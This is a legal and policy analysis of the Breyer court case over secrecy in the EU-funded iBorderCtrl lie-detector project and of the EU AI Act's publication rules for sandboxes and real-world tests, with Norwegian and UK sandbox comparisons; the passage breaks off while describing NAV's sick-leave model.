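The pilots' error rate may never have been calculated. Patrick Breyer's briefing on the case, *iBorderCtrl*, recounts two parliamentary questions he put to the EU's home affairs commissioner. The commissioner conceded that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classed as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others.

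### The request and the refusal

Breyer asked for the documents about the decision to authorise the project and those that the partners had written during it. The agency overlooked the authorisation documents and identified 15 from the project. In January 2019 it withheld 11 of these, released redacted versions of three, and pointed out that one was already public. CORDIS announced the border trials that same month, so the documents could still have informed a debate about whether and how to hold the trials.

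The agency said it was protecting the commercial interests of the project partners. It argued that competitors could copy the partners' methods, learn their weaknesses before bidding against them for contracts, and gain an unfair advantage in applying for patents. It added that investors might lose interest in technology that was no longer secret, and that disclosure could damage the reputations of the partners and people connected with them.

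### The test in Regulation 1049/2001

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law, presumes that the public can see any document an EU institution holds. Applicants don't have to give a reason. An institution that wants to refuse has to work through three steps, which the judges set out in the General Court of the European Union's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the Italian text of the first judgment:

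1. It identifies an exception that applies to the document, such as the one for commercial interests.
2. It explains how disclosure would specifically and actually harm the protected interest. The risk has to be real, not hypothetical.
3. It considers whether the harm extends to the whole document. If not, it releases the rest.

A document that passes all three steps stays secret "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure" (English text on the legal database BAILII). The burden then shifts to the applicant, who has to show that such an interest exists, and general appeals to openness aren't enough. Breyer therefore had to explain why reports he had never read were especially important. The judges read them in confidence and did not share them with him.

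Applicants seldom win by arguing that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Brussels law firm De Bandt, in *Breyer Case*, notes that the EU courts have repeatedly been reluctant to recognise such an interest. The title of Wyatt's critical study of the concept, *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, suggests much the same.

The grant agreement required the agency and the project partners to keep material marked "confidential" secret until four years after the project's planned end, and the partners had marked nearly everything Breyer wanted. The agency argued that researchers would be less willing to join EU projects if a freedom-of-information request could override the marking. The judges treated the marking as a sign that a document might be sensitive, but held that the agency still had to examine each document. They also thought the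 agency's fear was unfounded, because careful examination would protect researchers' legitimate secrets.

### What the General Court released

On 15 December 2021, the General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled part of the refusal but left the agency to decide exactly which passages to release.

| Project documents | Agency's decision in 2019 | General Court's ruling in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
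| Ethics adviser's first report; report on profiling and stigmatisation; legal and ethical review | Refused | Release the general discussion of policy, law and ethics; the assessment of iBorderCtrl itself can stay secret |
| Appointment of the ethics adviser | Refused | The agency gave no valid commercial reason for refusing |
| Analysis of requirements | Refused | Release border procedures and the survey of existing technology; the system's design can stay secret |
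| System architecture | Refused | Release general material carried over from other reports; the rest can stay secret |
| Data collection devices | Partly released | Also release descriptions of products on the market; the partners' recommendations can stay secret |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | Also release publicity aimed at people other than potential business partners |
| Quality management plan; two progress reports; two annual reports | Refused | The agency could withhold them entirely |
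| Yearly communication report | Already public | Not in dispute |

The three ethics and legal reports matter most for public debate. The judges found that parts of them described EU border policy, the relevant law and the questions that any automated lie detector would raise. The agency had been wrong to withhold these parts, they held, because the material drew on public sources and revealed nothing about the partners' methods. Other parts applied the same questions to iBorderCtrl, covering how the project handled profiling, the risk of stigmatising people, false alarms and missed liars, and the planned safeguards. The judges accepted that these passages contained or revealed know-how that competitors could exploit.

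The public thus gained a right to the part it needed least, since anyone can look up data protection law. Only the partners and the agency knew what the partners had written about the risk of wrongly accusing honest travellers. The agency could have blacked out the technical descriptions and left the risks readable, although the judges had a point that it is hard to assess a tool without describing it. If a competitor copied a safeguard against false accusations, travellers would presumably benefit.

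The judges were tougher on the agency's argument about reputation. They reasoned that the public already knew what iBorderCtrl was for and could work out that it raised ethical and legal concerns, so the existence of those concerns was not a commercial secret. The agency had also withheld the document on the ethics adviser's appointment, describing it as an ethical and legal assessment of the technology. This was a mistake that Breyer could not have discovered himself, but the judges opened the document and found a CV and a letter accepting the job.

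In March 2021, Breyer sent the judges a communication plan after removing its redactions by technical means, and he published it on his website. In the plan, the partners had written that using the technology at borders would require "a statutory legal basis". "To foster such legal reforms", they planned to approach members of parliament, the European Commission and border authorities. Breyer called this lobbying with research money. The judges criticised him for not waiting for their ruling and made him pay the costs of that filing. But they held that the agency had wrongly withheld plans to promote the project to people other than potential business partners. That group seems to include members of parliament.

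### Why the judges let the debate wait

The passages that stayed secret could be released only if there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Breyer argued that the public had paid for the research, that scientists needed to see the findings to check them, and that the project raised serious questions about fundamental rights. He also argued that voters and their representatives needed to decide whether they wanted such technology before the EU spent more on it.

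The General Court accepted much of this. It recognised a public interest in an informed, democratic debate about whether surveillance technologies of this kind are desirable and should be publicly funded, and it held that this interest deserved proper protection. But it thought people could hold that debate based on the project's results, which the partners had to disseminate under the Horizon 2020 rules. The partners also had to give the agency summaries for publication and provide free access to their peer-reviewed articles. The court found that Breyer had not shown this system to be inadequate.

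The judges also relied on iBorderCtrl being only a research project. Breyer had not claimed that anyone violated the rights of people in the pilots, so they took his real concern to be possible future use. This seems unfair to him, since the documents he was not allowed to read included those about risks and safeguards. The judges also noted that transparency carries less weight in an institution's administrative work, such as managing grants, than in lawmaking.

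Campaigners disagreed about how much Breyer had won. In its press release *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the recognition of a public interest in democratic oversight. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 was disappointed, in *EU* (2021), that this oversight would begin only after a project had ended. Both were right about the ruling, but the delay that ARTICLE 19 criticised had more effect on what Breyer could read.

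The agency's lawyer went further than the judges, according to Breyer, telling the court that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary" because research and development did not yet involve using the technology. The agency also worried that public comments taken out of context could put pressure on the people responsible and jeopardise the project. Breyer was the opposing party, so he may have chosen unflattering quotations. The written judgment records a more moderate argument from the agency, that the funding rules already balanced the public's interest in results against the partners' commercial interests.

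### The appeal

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. He no longer disputed that the remaining passages were commercially sensitive, and argued only that the public interest should prevail. The court dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023.

The court agreed that the public has a genuine interest in documents about publicly funded research, but held that this interest was too general to override the exception. ARTICLE 19's *EU* statement on the appeal quotes the standard that the need for transparency had to be "particularly pressing". The court also upheld the reasoning that publishing the results would satisfy the public interest in possible future uses of the technology.

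The De Bandt summary describes two mistakes that the Court of Justice found in the first judgment. The General Court had counted the right of EU institutions and member states to ask for the project's results as serving the public interest. But officials who receive information this way have to keep it confidential, so this right doesn't benefit the public.

The other mistake concerned the General Court's observation that the funding rules oblige researchers to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that a legal duty does not prove compliance, and cannot justify refusing documents that would let people check. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the court considered the rest of the reasoning sufficient without either point. Still, the point about rights is probably the most useful part of the judgment for future applicants. An authority can no longer refuse a request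 for a risk assessment merely by saying that the law required the developers to respect those rights.

In his press release on the judgment, *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Breyer drew three principles from the case: the EU may withhold only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public can request documents while research is still going on. ARTICLE 19 listed the same three as positive developments. The last two seem fair, but the first makes the ruling sound more favorable to disclosure than it was. The General Court had let the agency withhold four entire progress reports and an entire quality management plan, including how the partners divided up responsibilities.

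Breyer also said the released documents prove everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. The communication plan supports the narrower claim that the partners knew border forces would need a new legal basis to use it.

### Did publication come in time?

Whether the debate could wait depends on what the partners published afterwards and what people could still change by then. The public deliverables listed on CORDIS include a flyer, a yearly communication report and the project's website. More than five years after the project ended, and after the grant agreement's four-year confidentiality period had run out, AlgorithmWatch still could not get the reports describing the pilots and their results.

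AlgorithmWatch had repeated Breyer's request word for word. The agency gave AlgorithmWatch redacted versions of the quality management plan and the four progress and annual reports, all of which the General Court had allowed the agency to withhold entirely. At least some of their content was evidently harmless by then. But in one annual report, the agency blacked out the section on ethics monitoring except for a generic introduction. It also blacked out almost all of the report on profiling and stigmatisation, including the discussion of false positives.

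The partners published some useful research. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik could criticise the 32-person experiment because the developers had described it in a scientific paper. However, the developers at Manchester Metropolitan University had patented the technology and were selling it through a company, according to Breyer, so they had a financial interest in good results.

The missing error rate is a more serious problem for the judges' reasoning, because later publication can't supply a number that nobody measured. If outsiders had seen the test plan before the pilots, they could have asked how the partners would count false accusations and whether they would compare groups, and the partners could have changed the test. After the pilots, critics could only point out what was missing so that later projects might do better.

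Waiting also prevents part of the debate that the judges said they wanted to protect, because once a project is finished, it is too late to decide whether public money should fund it. Researchers on another EU-funded project, TRESSPASS, built on iBorderCtrl's results and developed an interview system that looked for signs of insincerity in facial expressions, gestures and posture.

The line between research and use was also less clear than the agency suggested. In a project document that AlgorithmWatch later obtained, the partners wrote that they had designed the system for "quick real world deployment" once the funding ended. The Commission told Reuters in 2021 that it had not expected iBorderCtrl to deliver ready-made technologies or products. Both statements could be true, since a funder can expect less than the developers hope for. But the sooner developers want to reach the market, the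 less time there is for a debate that starts only when the results are available.

The courts have a reasonable defence. They had to decide whether the agency's refusal was lawful in January 2019, when nobody could know how little the partners would publish. If controversy alone could defeat the commercial exception, the exception would offer little protection to anyone working on a sensitive subject. The secrecy didn't prevent all debate either. Journalists, academics and members of parliament criticised iBorderCtrl while it was still running, and the partners said on their website that they had helped to start a public debate (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). AlgorithmWatch names no border force that has adopted the lie detector, so people still seem to have the chance to object to its use.

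Critics could debate iBorderCtrl early on only because the project's existence and purpose were public. They argued about lie detectors in general and a small laboratory experiment, without access to the project partners' own risk assessment. Regulation 1049/2001 allows partial release, so the courts could have protected the software's design and still required the agency to release the risk assessment and the plan for measuring errors. This did not happen because the General Court was willing to treat an assessment of the risks to travellers as the developers' know-how.

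### Secrecy in other border projects

iBorderCtrl was unusually controversial, so the agency might have guarded it more closely than most projects. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech*, the result of an 18-month investigation called Automation on the Move, suggests otherwise. The researchers examined more than 20 EU-funded projects on border surveillance and migration, including drones, biometric identification and automated risk assessment. The projects came from Horizon 2020 and its successor, Horizon Europe.

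The Research Executive Agency told the researchers to limit their requests to 10 documents per project. It then treated their separate requests about several projects as one, which left them with three documents per project. The grant agreement they received for the NESTOR project had 170 redacted pages. For two other projects, MELCHIOR and ODYSSEUS, almost none of the deliverables that were supposed to be public had appeared, although their due dates had passed. Some project websites had gone offline.

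An agency with limited staff needs some way to handle large requests, but a cap of three documents makes applicants guess which ones are worth having before they can see them. In the iBorderCtrl case, the agency had identified 15 documents and described one of them incorrectly.

Some of the research was also put to practical use. AlgorithmWatch found that Greek authorities had used surveillance outputs from the ANDROMEDA project, and that components from two other projects were used in working border security tools. Between 2014 and 2022, the EU allocated more than €250 million to 49 border technology projects.

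The EU requires an ethics review of every proposal. Applicants complete a checklist about their own project, and reviewers assess the ethical issues. The General Court cited iBorderCtrl's legal and ethical assessments and its independent ethics adviser as signs of serious attention to fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch found that reviewers had rejected only one border security proposal on ethical grounds in the two Horizon programmes. That project, EMERALD, had potential military uses, yet the EU approved others that openly listed military bodies among their possible users.

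A single rejection doesn't prove that the reviews are lax. Reviewers may demand changes instead of rejecting a proposal, and applicants may avoid ideas they expect to fail. The inconsistent treatment of military uses is more worrying. AlgorithmWatch also judged many of the assessments superficial, with plenty about data protection and little about bias or fairness. It campaigns for stricter rules on border technology, so it isn't neutral, but outsiders can hardly check its verdict because the agency withholds the reviews. The public also can't verify that the reviewers are independent.

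Neither court told the EU to change how it funds research. Breyer obtained about 45 documents, many heavily redacted, and the agency had to pay half of his ordinary legal costs. He has since proposed that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency investigate the likely effects of surveillance research before the EU invites bids for it. AlgorithmWatch wants the EU to publish ethics checklists, reviewers' documents and plans for reducing risks, and to lower the threshold for an overriding public interest. It was still making these demands when it reported, so the newer Horizon Europe programme had evidently not met them. AlgorithmWatch also sees a chance to set transparency standards through the AI Act, although the Act does not ban emotion recognition at borders.

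## What the EU AI Act requires to be published about tests

AlgorithmWatch's hope that the AI Act could set transparency standards depends on what the Act requires people to publish. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, requires developers and regulators to document a good deal about AI tests, but mostly for each other. An authority can supervise an entire test without having to publish any document specifically about it.

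Some tests fall outside the Act. Article 2 exempts research, development and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory experiment like iBorderCtrl's would therefore create no duty under the Act to report or publish anything. Article 2 also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. For other tests, the rules depend on whether the developer is working inside a regulatory sandbox.

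### Documents from a sandbox

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. Each sandbox project produces its own documents. The authority running the sandbox also reports every year on the sandbox as a whole to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, and to the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives.

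| Document | Contents | Who sees it, and when | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox plan | Objectives, conditions, timetable and methods, including the plan for any real-world test | The provider and the authority, before the test | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish it |
| Written proof | The activities the provider completed successfully | The provider, on request, after the test; it can show the proof to the bodies that check its product | Nothing, unless someone chooses to publish it |
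| Exit report | Activities, results and lessons | The provider and the authority, after the test; the Commission and the AI Board only if the provider agrees | The report, but only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree |
| Annual report | Progress, incidents, lessons and recommendations for the whole sandbox | The AI Office and the AI Board, from one year after the sandbox opens | The report or an abstract of it, online |
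| Project summary (Article 59) | Aims and expected results of a project that reuses personal data | Anyone, on the authority's website; the Act sets no date | The summary, without sensitive operational data of police, border, immigration or asylum authorities |
| List of sandboxes | Planned and existing sandboxes, but not the projects in them | Anyone, at any time | The whole list |

The exit report would tell outsiders the most, but the provider can veto its publication. Even the Commission can't read it without the provider's agreement. The sentence on publication is the same in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, which reproduces the text from before the 2026 amendments, so lawmakers could have weakened the veto when they amended the Act but didn't. The rule is less open than even CIPL and the appliedAI Institute for Europe, both close to the industry, had recommended.

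Letting companies veto publication will probably distort the public record, because they have a strong incentive to publish favourable reports and withhold unfavourable ones. Readers won't know how many reports are unpublished, since the Act requires a public list of sandboxes but not of their projects or participants. Without such a list, it is also hard to notice if an authority keeps favouring the same firms.

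The secrecy matters more because the exit report can help a company get its product to market. The EU AI Act requires market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products on sale) and the organisations that certify products to take the report "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent, though the report itself doesn't certify the product. A hiring system could complete its assessment faster because of a report that no job applicant is allowed to read.

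The best argument for the veto is that a developer may admit more in a report it can keep private. But the Act already gives developers another reason to be open with officials. An authority can't fine a participant for breaking the Act if the participant keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. That protection weakens the case for letting companies also suppress the main findings.

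Annual reports are not subject to this veto, and they must cover incidents as well as successes. But each report describes a whole sandbox, so it may cover a dozen projects in one paragraph, and an authority can publish just an abstract. Marcelin, like Ahern, thinks some providers might seek out lenient national sandboxes. Full reports would help outsiders spot these, but abstracts probably wouldn't. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day won't have to produce an annual report until August 2028.

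The project summary is therefore the only document about an individual project that an authority must publish even if the provider objects. The duty comes from Article 59, which lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, such as hospital records, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain fields, including public safety, health, the environment, transport and public services. The summary gives the project's aims and expected results, which is useful for an early debate about whether the project should go ahead. Article 59 does not require anyone to add the actual results later.

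### The Commission's detailed rules

*Article 58* of the EU AI Act leaves much of the procedure to the European Commission, including detailed rules on exit reports. The Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), released for comment on 2 December 2025, was somewhat more open than the Act.

Under the draft, the company could still block publication of the full exit report, but the authority no longer could. It would have to publish the report without undue delay if the company agreed. The authority could also publish "relevant key findings" from the report, as long as they contained nothing confidential and no sensitive operational data from police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. Information would be treated as disclosable unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential.

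This presumption would put some of the work on the company, which would have to identify its secrets at the start "to the best of their ability". But a company that has to mark its secrets before it knows the results may mark nearly everything to be safe, as the iBorderCtrl partners did. The European Commission's draft had no procedure for challenging a company's markings.

The draft also set modest minimum contents for an exit report. The authority would describe the legal questions it examined and how it resolved them, record any serious incidents, and set out lessons for others. It could do this without giving an error rate or the number of people in the test, although Article 57 does require the report to include results. Such reports would be more useful to another developer with the same legal problem than to someone the system had misjudged.

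The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, commented on the draft in March 2026. It asked the Commission to clarify how the two rules on publication fitted together, including whether an authority could publish key findings only when the participant had refused to release the full report. This matters because if an authority can publish the findings over a company's objection, the veto protects only the full text. That would be close to the two-part report that the appliedAI Institute for Europe proposed. The EDPS also pointed out that the draft would make authorities publish their annual reports, whereas the Act lets them publish abstracts.

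The Commission adopted the regulation on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, reproduces its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a regulation but are not binding by themselves. One recital calls for "a wide dissemination of the outcomes" so that other developers and the wider market can learn from them. Another says that publishing the results of individual projects is meant to encourage dialogue with people outside the sandbox. But a third says that authorities should respect confidentiality.

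The recital on exit reports also deals with translation "whenever the written proof and exit report are published", which implies that authorities won't publish all of them. The regulation couldn't have required them to publish every report, because it ranks below the Act and can't remove the provider's veto over publishing the full report.

The draft Act's recitals provided for data protection authorities to take part in sandbox projects that used personal data. The adopted recitals add that other bodies, including those that protect fundamental rights, should be involved in projects that touch on their work. The EDPS had asked for closer cooperation of this kind. This change could improve scrutiny even if nothing is published. For example, an equality body that sees a hiring tool's results inside the sandbox can object to them on applicants' behalf, though applicants would have to trust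 that it had done so.

### The confidentiality rule

Article 78 applies across all these provisions and requires everyone who applies the Act to protect the information they obtain in doing so. It covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, and also inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

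Article 78 starts from confidentiality, unlike Regulation 1049/2001, the law in Breyer's case, which presumes public access. Article 78 also has no test that weighs secrecy against an overriding public interest. It makes an exception where EU trade secrets law already permits disclosure, such as for journalism and whistleblowing, but this helps people who already have the information more than people trying to get it.

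Not everything in a sandbox is secret by law. The duty of confidentiality applies "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes national freedom-of-information laws. Both sides must agree before an exit report is published on the EU's information platform, but this rule doesn't settle what a national authority should do when a journalist requests a copy. Some authorities will probably treat the lack of agreement as a reason to refuse, and national courts may have to decide whether they can.

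Documents may be easier to request from the new EU-level sandbox that the 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to set up. The sandbox would cover AI systems that the Commission supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is separate from the EU's evaluations of the models themselves. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, Regulation 1049/2001 should apply to its files. Applicants would then benefit from a presumption of access, but would face the same exception for commercial interests that caused most of Breyer's arguments to fail.

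### Tests outside a sandbox

A developer who doesn't want a regulator looking over its shoulder can test a high-risk system under the EU AI Act's *Article 60* instead. It still has to go through several steps:

1. The provider writes a plan for the test and sends it to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place.
2. The authority approves the plan or rejects it. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't recognise approval by silence.
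3. The provider registers the test, in most cases in an EU database.
4. The test runs for up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
5. The provider reports serious incidents to the authority during the test, and the final outcomes afterwards.

Approval by silence protects developers from slow officials, but it weakens accountability. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, a test on members of the public can go ahead without any official having judged it acceptable, so critics have no decision to ask the reasons for. The authority can still inspect the test without warning, but if it was too busy to respond within 30 days, it may not have the staff for inspections either.

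Under Article 71 of the Act, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see the registration entry for a real-world test, unless the provider consents to making it public. Annex IX requires the provider to enter an identification number, the names and contact details of the provider and the deployers, a short description of the system and its purpose, a summary of the test plan, and any suspension or termination. Publishing the entry would inform the public about the test and give away few secrets.

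Providers of police, migration, asylum and border systems register tests in a secure non-public section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities, usually data protection authorities, can open. Article 49 also exempts these entries from including a summary of the test plan. Tests of a border lie detector like iBorderCtrl would be registered in this section. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, register their tests at national level instead.

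The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act left these registration rules unchanged but widened the range of tests. Article 60 originally covered systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. It now also covers AI in some products subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys. Under the new Article 60a, member states can also allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including cars, trains and aircraft.

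A country that uses Article 60a must notify the Commission of its framework for such tests, require a test plan for each one and apply most of the protections in Article 60, including informed consent. It doesn't have to apply the duty to register, probably because lawmakers designed the database for the list of sensitive uses, not for vehicles. The result is less openness than in Israel, where the responsible ministry must publish the basic facts about trials of self-driving cars. Article 60a doesn't stop a member state from doing the same.

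### Telling the people in the test

The Act entitles people in a test to much more information than the general public. Under Article 61, a provider testing a system outside a sandbox must get participants' informed consent before they take part. It must explain the test's purpose, how long it will last, any likely inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or ignored. It must also tell participants that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Participants receive a dated copy of their consent, the provider's contact details and the test's identification number.

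This meets several of van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment, since the subjects know about it and can leave. It also offers them much more than the British asylum pilots did. If an EU country ran similar pilots outside a sandbox, and the tools counted as high-risk, officials would need each claimant's consent, because the Act makes no exception for asylum. Claimants would therefore know about the test, but officials would still register it in the non-public section, so voters might not know about it.

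As an exception, law enforcement authorities can test a system without consent if asking for it "would prevent the AI system from being tested". Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people involved, and the authorities must delete their personal data afterwards.

Read literally, these safeguards let the police run the software and count its matches but not act on them. Being stopped and questioned because of a false match is surely a negative effect, and on this reading so is being arrested because of a correct one. Such a test would be much less risky for the public but also less realistic, since nobody would learn how officers respond to an alert. The EU AI Act doesn't define a negative effect, so a police force might argue for a narrower reading, and people who don't know they were in a test would find it hard to object.

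Deleting the footage protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence that an independent researcher would need to check the error rate. Outsiders then have to rely on whatever figures the police recorded.

Articles 60 and 61 apply only to tests outside sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the provider agree case by case on "appropriate safeguards", which may or may not include consent. A provider could therefore have weaker duties to its test subjects under a regulator's supervision than without it. Data protection law still applies in both cases, and a conscientious authority would presumably insist on consent wherever it was practical. But test subjects would have to rely on the authority to do so, because the sandbox plan that contains the safeguards isn't public.

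### A hiring tool

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer agrees to try it on real applications for four months. The Act treats such tools as high-risk. If the company runs the test outside a sandbox, each applicant must receive the information in Article 61 and consent before the tool ranks them. An applicant can refuse, or withdraw later and ask the company to delete her data. She may still worry that refusing will hurt her chances, even if she is told it won't.

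The applicant has the test's identification number, but she can't see its database entry unless the company has agreed to make it public. A journalist or trade union looking for tests of hiring software would find only those public entries too. When the test ends, the company reports the outcome to the market surveillance authority, but neither has to publish it, so the applicant may never learn whether the tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men.

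The applicants themselves may be the best source of public information. A test on 500 applicants gives the basic facts to 500 people with a reason to care, and Article 61 does not oblige them to keep quiet. One of them could give the test's number to a reporter, who could then use it to ask the authority for the outcome under national freedom-of-information law.

If the company enters a sandbox instead, a competent authority will examine the tool more closely, but the applicant may find out less. The authority might not require the applicant's consent, and the company can block publication of the exit report. The company probably couldn't reuse old job applications under Article 59, because ranking candidates for a private employer is unlikely to serve a substantial public interest in one of the listed fields. Without that reuse, there would be no project summary. The only public document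 the Act guarantees would be the annual report, which might not mention the tool.

### A police face-matching tool

Suppose a police force wants to try software that compares faces in recorded camera footage with photographs of wanted people. (Live face recognition in public places falls under a separate ban with exceptions, and calling it a test under Article 60 doesn't avoid the ban.) Outside a sandbox, the force or its supplier needs approval for a test plan, just as the hiring company does. The applicant will probably say that it can't ask everyone in the footage for consent. The authority could reply that the force should start with volunteers, and it may be the only outsider able to make that point.

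If the authority accepts the exception, nobody has to inform the people in the footage. The test goes into the non-public section of the database, without a summary of the plan. The police report the outcome to the authority and delete the personal data. A citizen could appear in the footage every day of the test and find no public record of it. She could send the force a freedom-of-information request, but only if she suspected a test, and the force could refuse it on public security grounds.

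The public might learn more about a test run inside a sandbox. If the police reuse personal data under Article 59, such as mugshots from old investigations, the authority has to publish a short summary of the project and its expected results. It can leave out sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as operational data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Disclosing that the force is testing face-matching software on recorded footage wouldn't normally jeopardise proceedings, so under a fair reading of the exception, the public would still know that the test exists. The annual report would also cover the sandbox, including any incidents.

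A job applicant is likely to learn more about a test outside a sandbox, where consent is mandatory, while someone filmed by a police camera has a better chance of hearing about a test inside one.

### Police sandboxes or hurried laws

There is a dispute about whether the police should take part in sandboxes at all. The lawyer Michael Kolain has argued that police sandboxes are a more open route than hurried legislation. Digital-rights groups, including EDRi, have criticised the Act's special treatment of the police. They object in particular to the non-public section of the database, because it hides the systems that can do people the most harm.

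Kolain's argument has some merit. A parliament that creates a new police power in the weeks after an attack often votes on technology that nobody has tested independently. In a sandbox, a regulator sees the system before the police depend on it, data protection officials take part whenever the system uses personal data, and the regulator can stop the test if a serious risk to people's rights can't be reduced. If members of parliament then received the results, they could write a better law.

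But even hurried legislation is more public than a sandbox. Anyone can read a bill, opposition parties can attack it, and voters can see who supported it. A sandbox plan is an agreement between officials and the developer, and a successful trial can build support before the public has had any say. The public can follow the process only if somebody publishes the findings, and the Act doesn't guarantee that.

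When a police force develops its own tool, it is the provider, so the veto over publishing the exit report belongs to a public body with no competitors. A government could instruct its police to agree to publication. Parliament could also make publication a condition of letting police into a sandbox, since Article 59 already requires a specific basis in EU or national law before anyone reuses personal data there for law enforcement. That condition would make a police sandbox more open than a rushed bill, but without it Kolain's argument depends on the goodwill of the people running the test.

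The critics have a strong case about the database. Annex IX does not require police to disclose where a test is taking place or which suspects it involves, which they may have good reasons to hide. A public entry with the name of the force, the type of system and its purpose would reveal less than police forces often reveal when they buy software. If publishing even that much during a test seemed too risky, the law could have delayed publication until afterwards instead of ruling it out.

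### Consent and legality since the 2021 draft

*Regulatory sandboxes in the AI Act* (2023), by Thomas Buocz, Sebastian Pfotenhauer and Iris Eisenberger, examines the Commission's original 2021 proposal and raises problems of consent and legality. The principle of legality requires officials to have a sufficiently clear legal basis for what they do, especially when it affects people's rights.

The original proposal for the AI Act provided for sandboxes and for the reuse of personal data in them, but it had no separate rules for real-world testing and didn't require test subjects' consent. Authorities would have to send annual reports to the Commission and the Board, but not put them online. The proposal did already require a short summary of each project that reuses personal data to be published.

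The final Act addresses much of the concern about consent. During the negotiations, lawmakers added Articles 60 and 61, which give test subjects a right to be told, to refuse and to leave. But these rights apply only to tests outside sandboxes. Inside sandboxes, the setting Buocz and colleagues were writing about, whether subjects get such rights still depends on what the authority negotiates.

The Act and its implementing regulation give sandboxes a clearer legal basis than the proposal did. The Act now defines a sandbox plan, limits what participants can do with personal data and states when an authority can suspend a project. The implementing regulation adds common rules on admission, and its recitals give rejected applicants a right to reasons and an appeal. Developers benefit most from these changes, however. A person in a sandbox test can read the general rules on safeguards in the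 Official Journal, but the specific rules that apply to her are in a plan that isn't published.

### More time and more sandboxes

The EU has so far had little chance to see how these rules work. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for national sandboxes. It gave member states another year to set up the sandboxes and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect.

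The EU is also encouraging sandboxes of every kind. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on common principles for them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). They set out minimum elements for a shared framework, accepted temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, and called for a low administrative burden on both authorities and innovators. The recommendation isn't binding, so it can't oblige an authority to publish anything.

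The recommendation could still matter for disclosure. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that the Commission's September proposal for it was a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, as well as an exercise in coordination. If this is right, sandbox results will become evidence about which rules Europe can do without. The General Court noted in Breyer's case that transparency carries more weight in lawmaking than in administration. Exit reports that help governments decide which laws to relax would be much closer to lawmaking, so the case for letting a company keep them private would be weaker.

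## Sandbox reports published by regulators in Norway and the United Kingdom

Sandbox results already feed into lawmaking in Norway. The data protection authority, Datatilsynet, publishes reports on projects in its AI sandbox, and some of them call for new legislation. Two British regulators also publish sandbox reports: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. These schemes are a useful comparison with the EU's AI Act, under which a company can block publication of its exit report.

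### Norway's sandbox

In Datatilsynet's sandbox, officials and participants work through questions of data protection law together. Datatilsynet explains in *NAV*, the English summary of one project, that the officials don't approve products and that participants can ignore their advice. Datatilsynet's list includes reports on an education project with the City of Oslo and on a company that wanted to profile employees by the cyber security risk they pose.

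Regulators write some sandbox reports, and participants write others. Datatilsynet wrote up the NAV project but let Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, an insurance industry body, write the final report on its own plan for a channel where the public could report suspected insurance fraud. Datatilsynet says the banking group Eika and the consultancy KPMG also wrote the report on their anti-money-laundering project. Participants who write their own report have more control over what goes into it, although two regulators advised on each of these projects.

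Datatilsynet drew on both projects when it responded to finance ministry consultations on changing the law. Another Datatilsynet report, on using machine learning to archive documents, recommends new archive legislation. Because the reports are public, anyone who disagrees with the regulator's proposals can examine some of the reasoning behind them.

### NAV's sick-leave model

NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. It has to hold a meeting with the employee, the employer and usually the doctor by week 26 of an absence, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. NAV decides in week 17 whether to call one, and it suspected it was calling too many.

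The model would estimate the length of the absence and recommend for or against a meeting, but the NAV adviser would make the decision. In an early design, the adviser also saw three factors pointing to a longer absence, three pointing to a shorter one, and the employer's and employee's views on whether they needed to meet.

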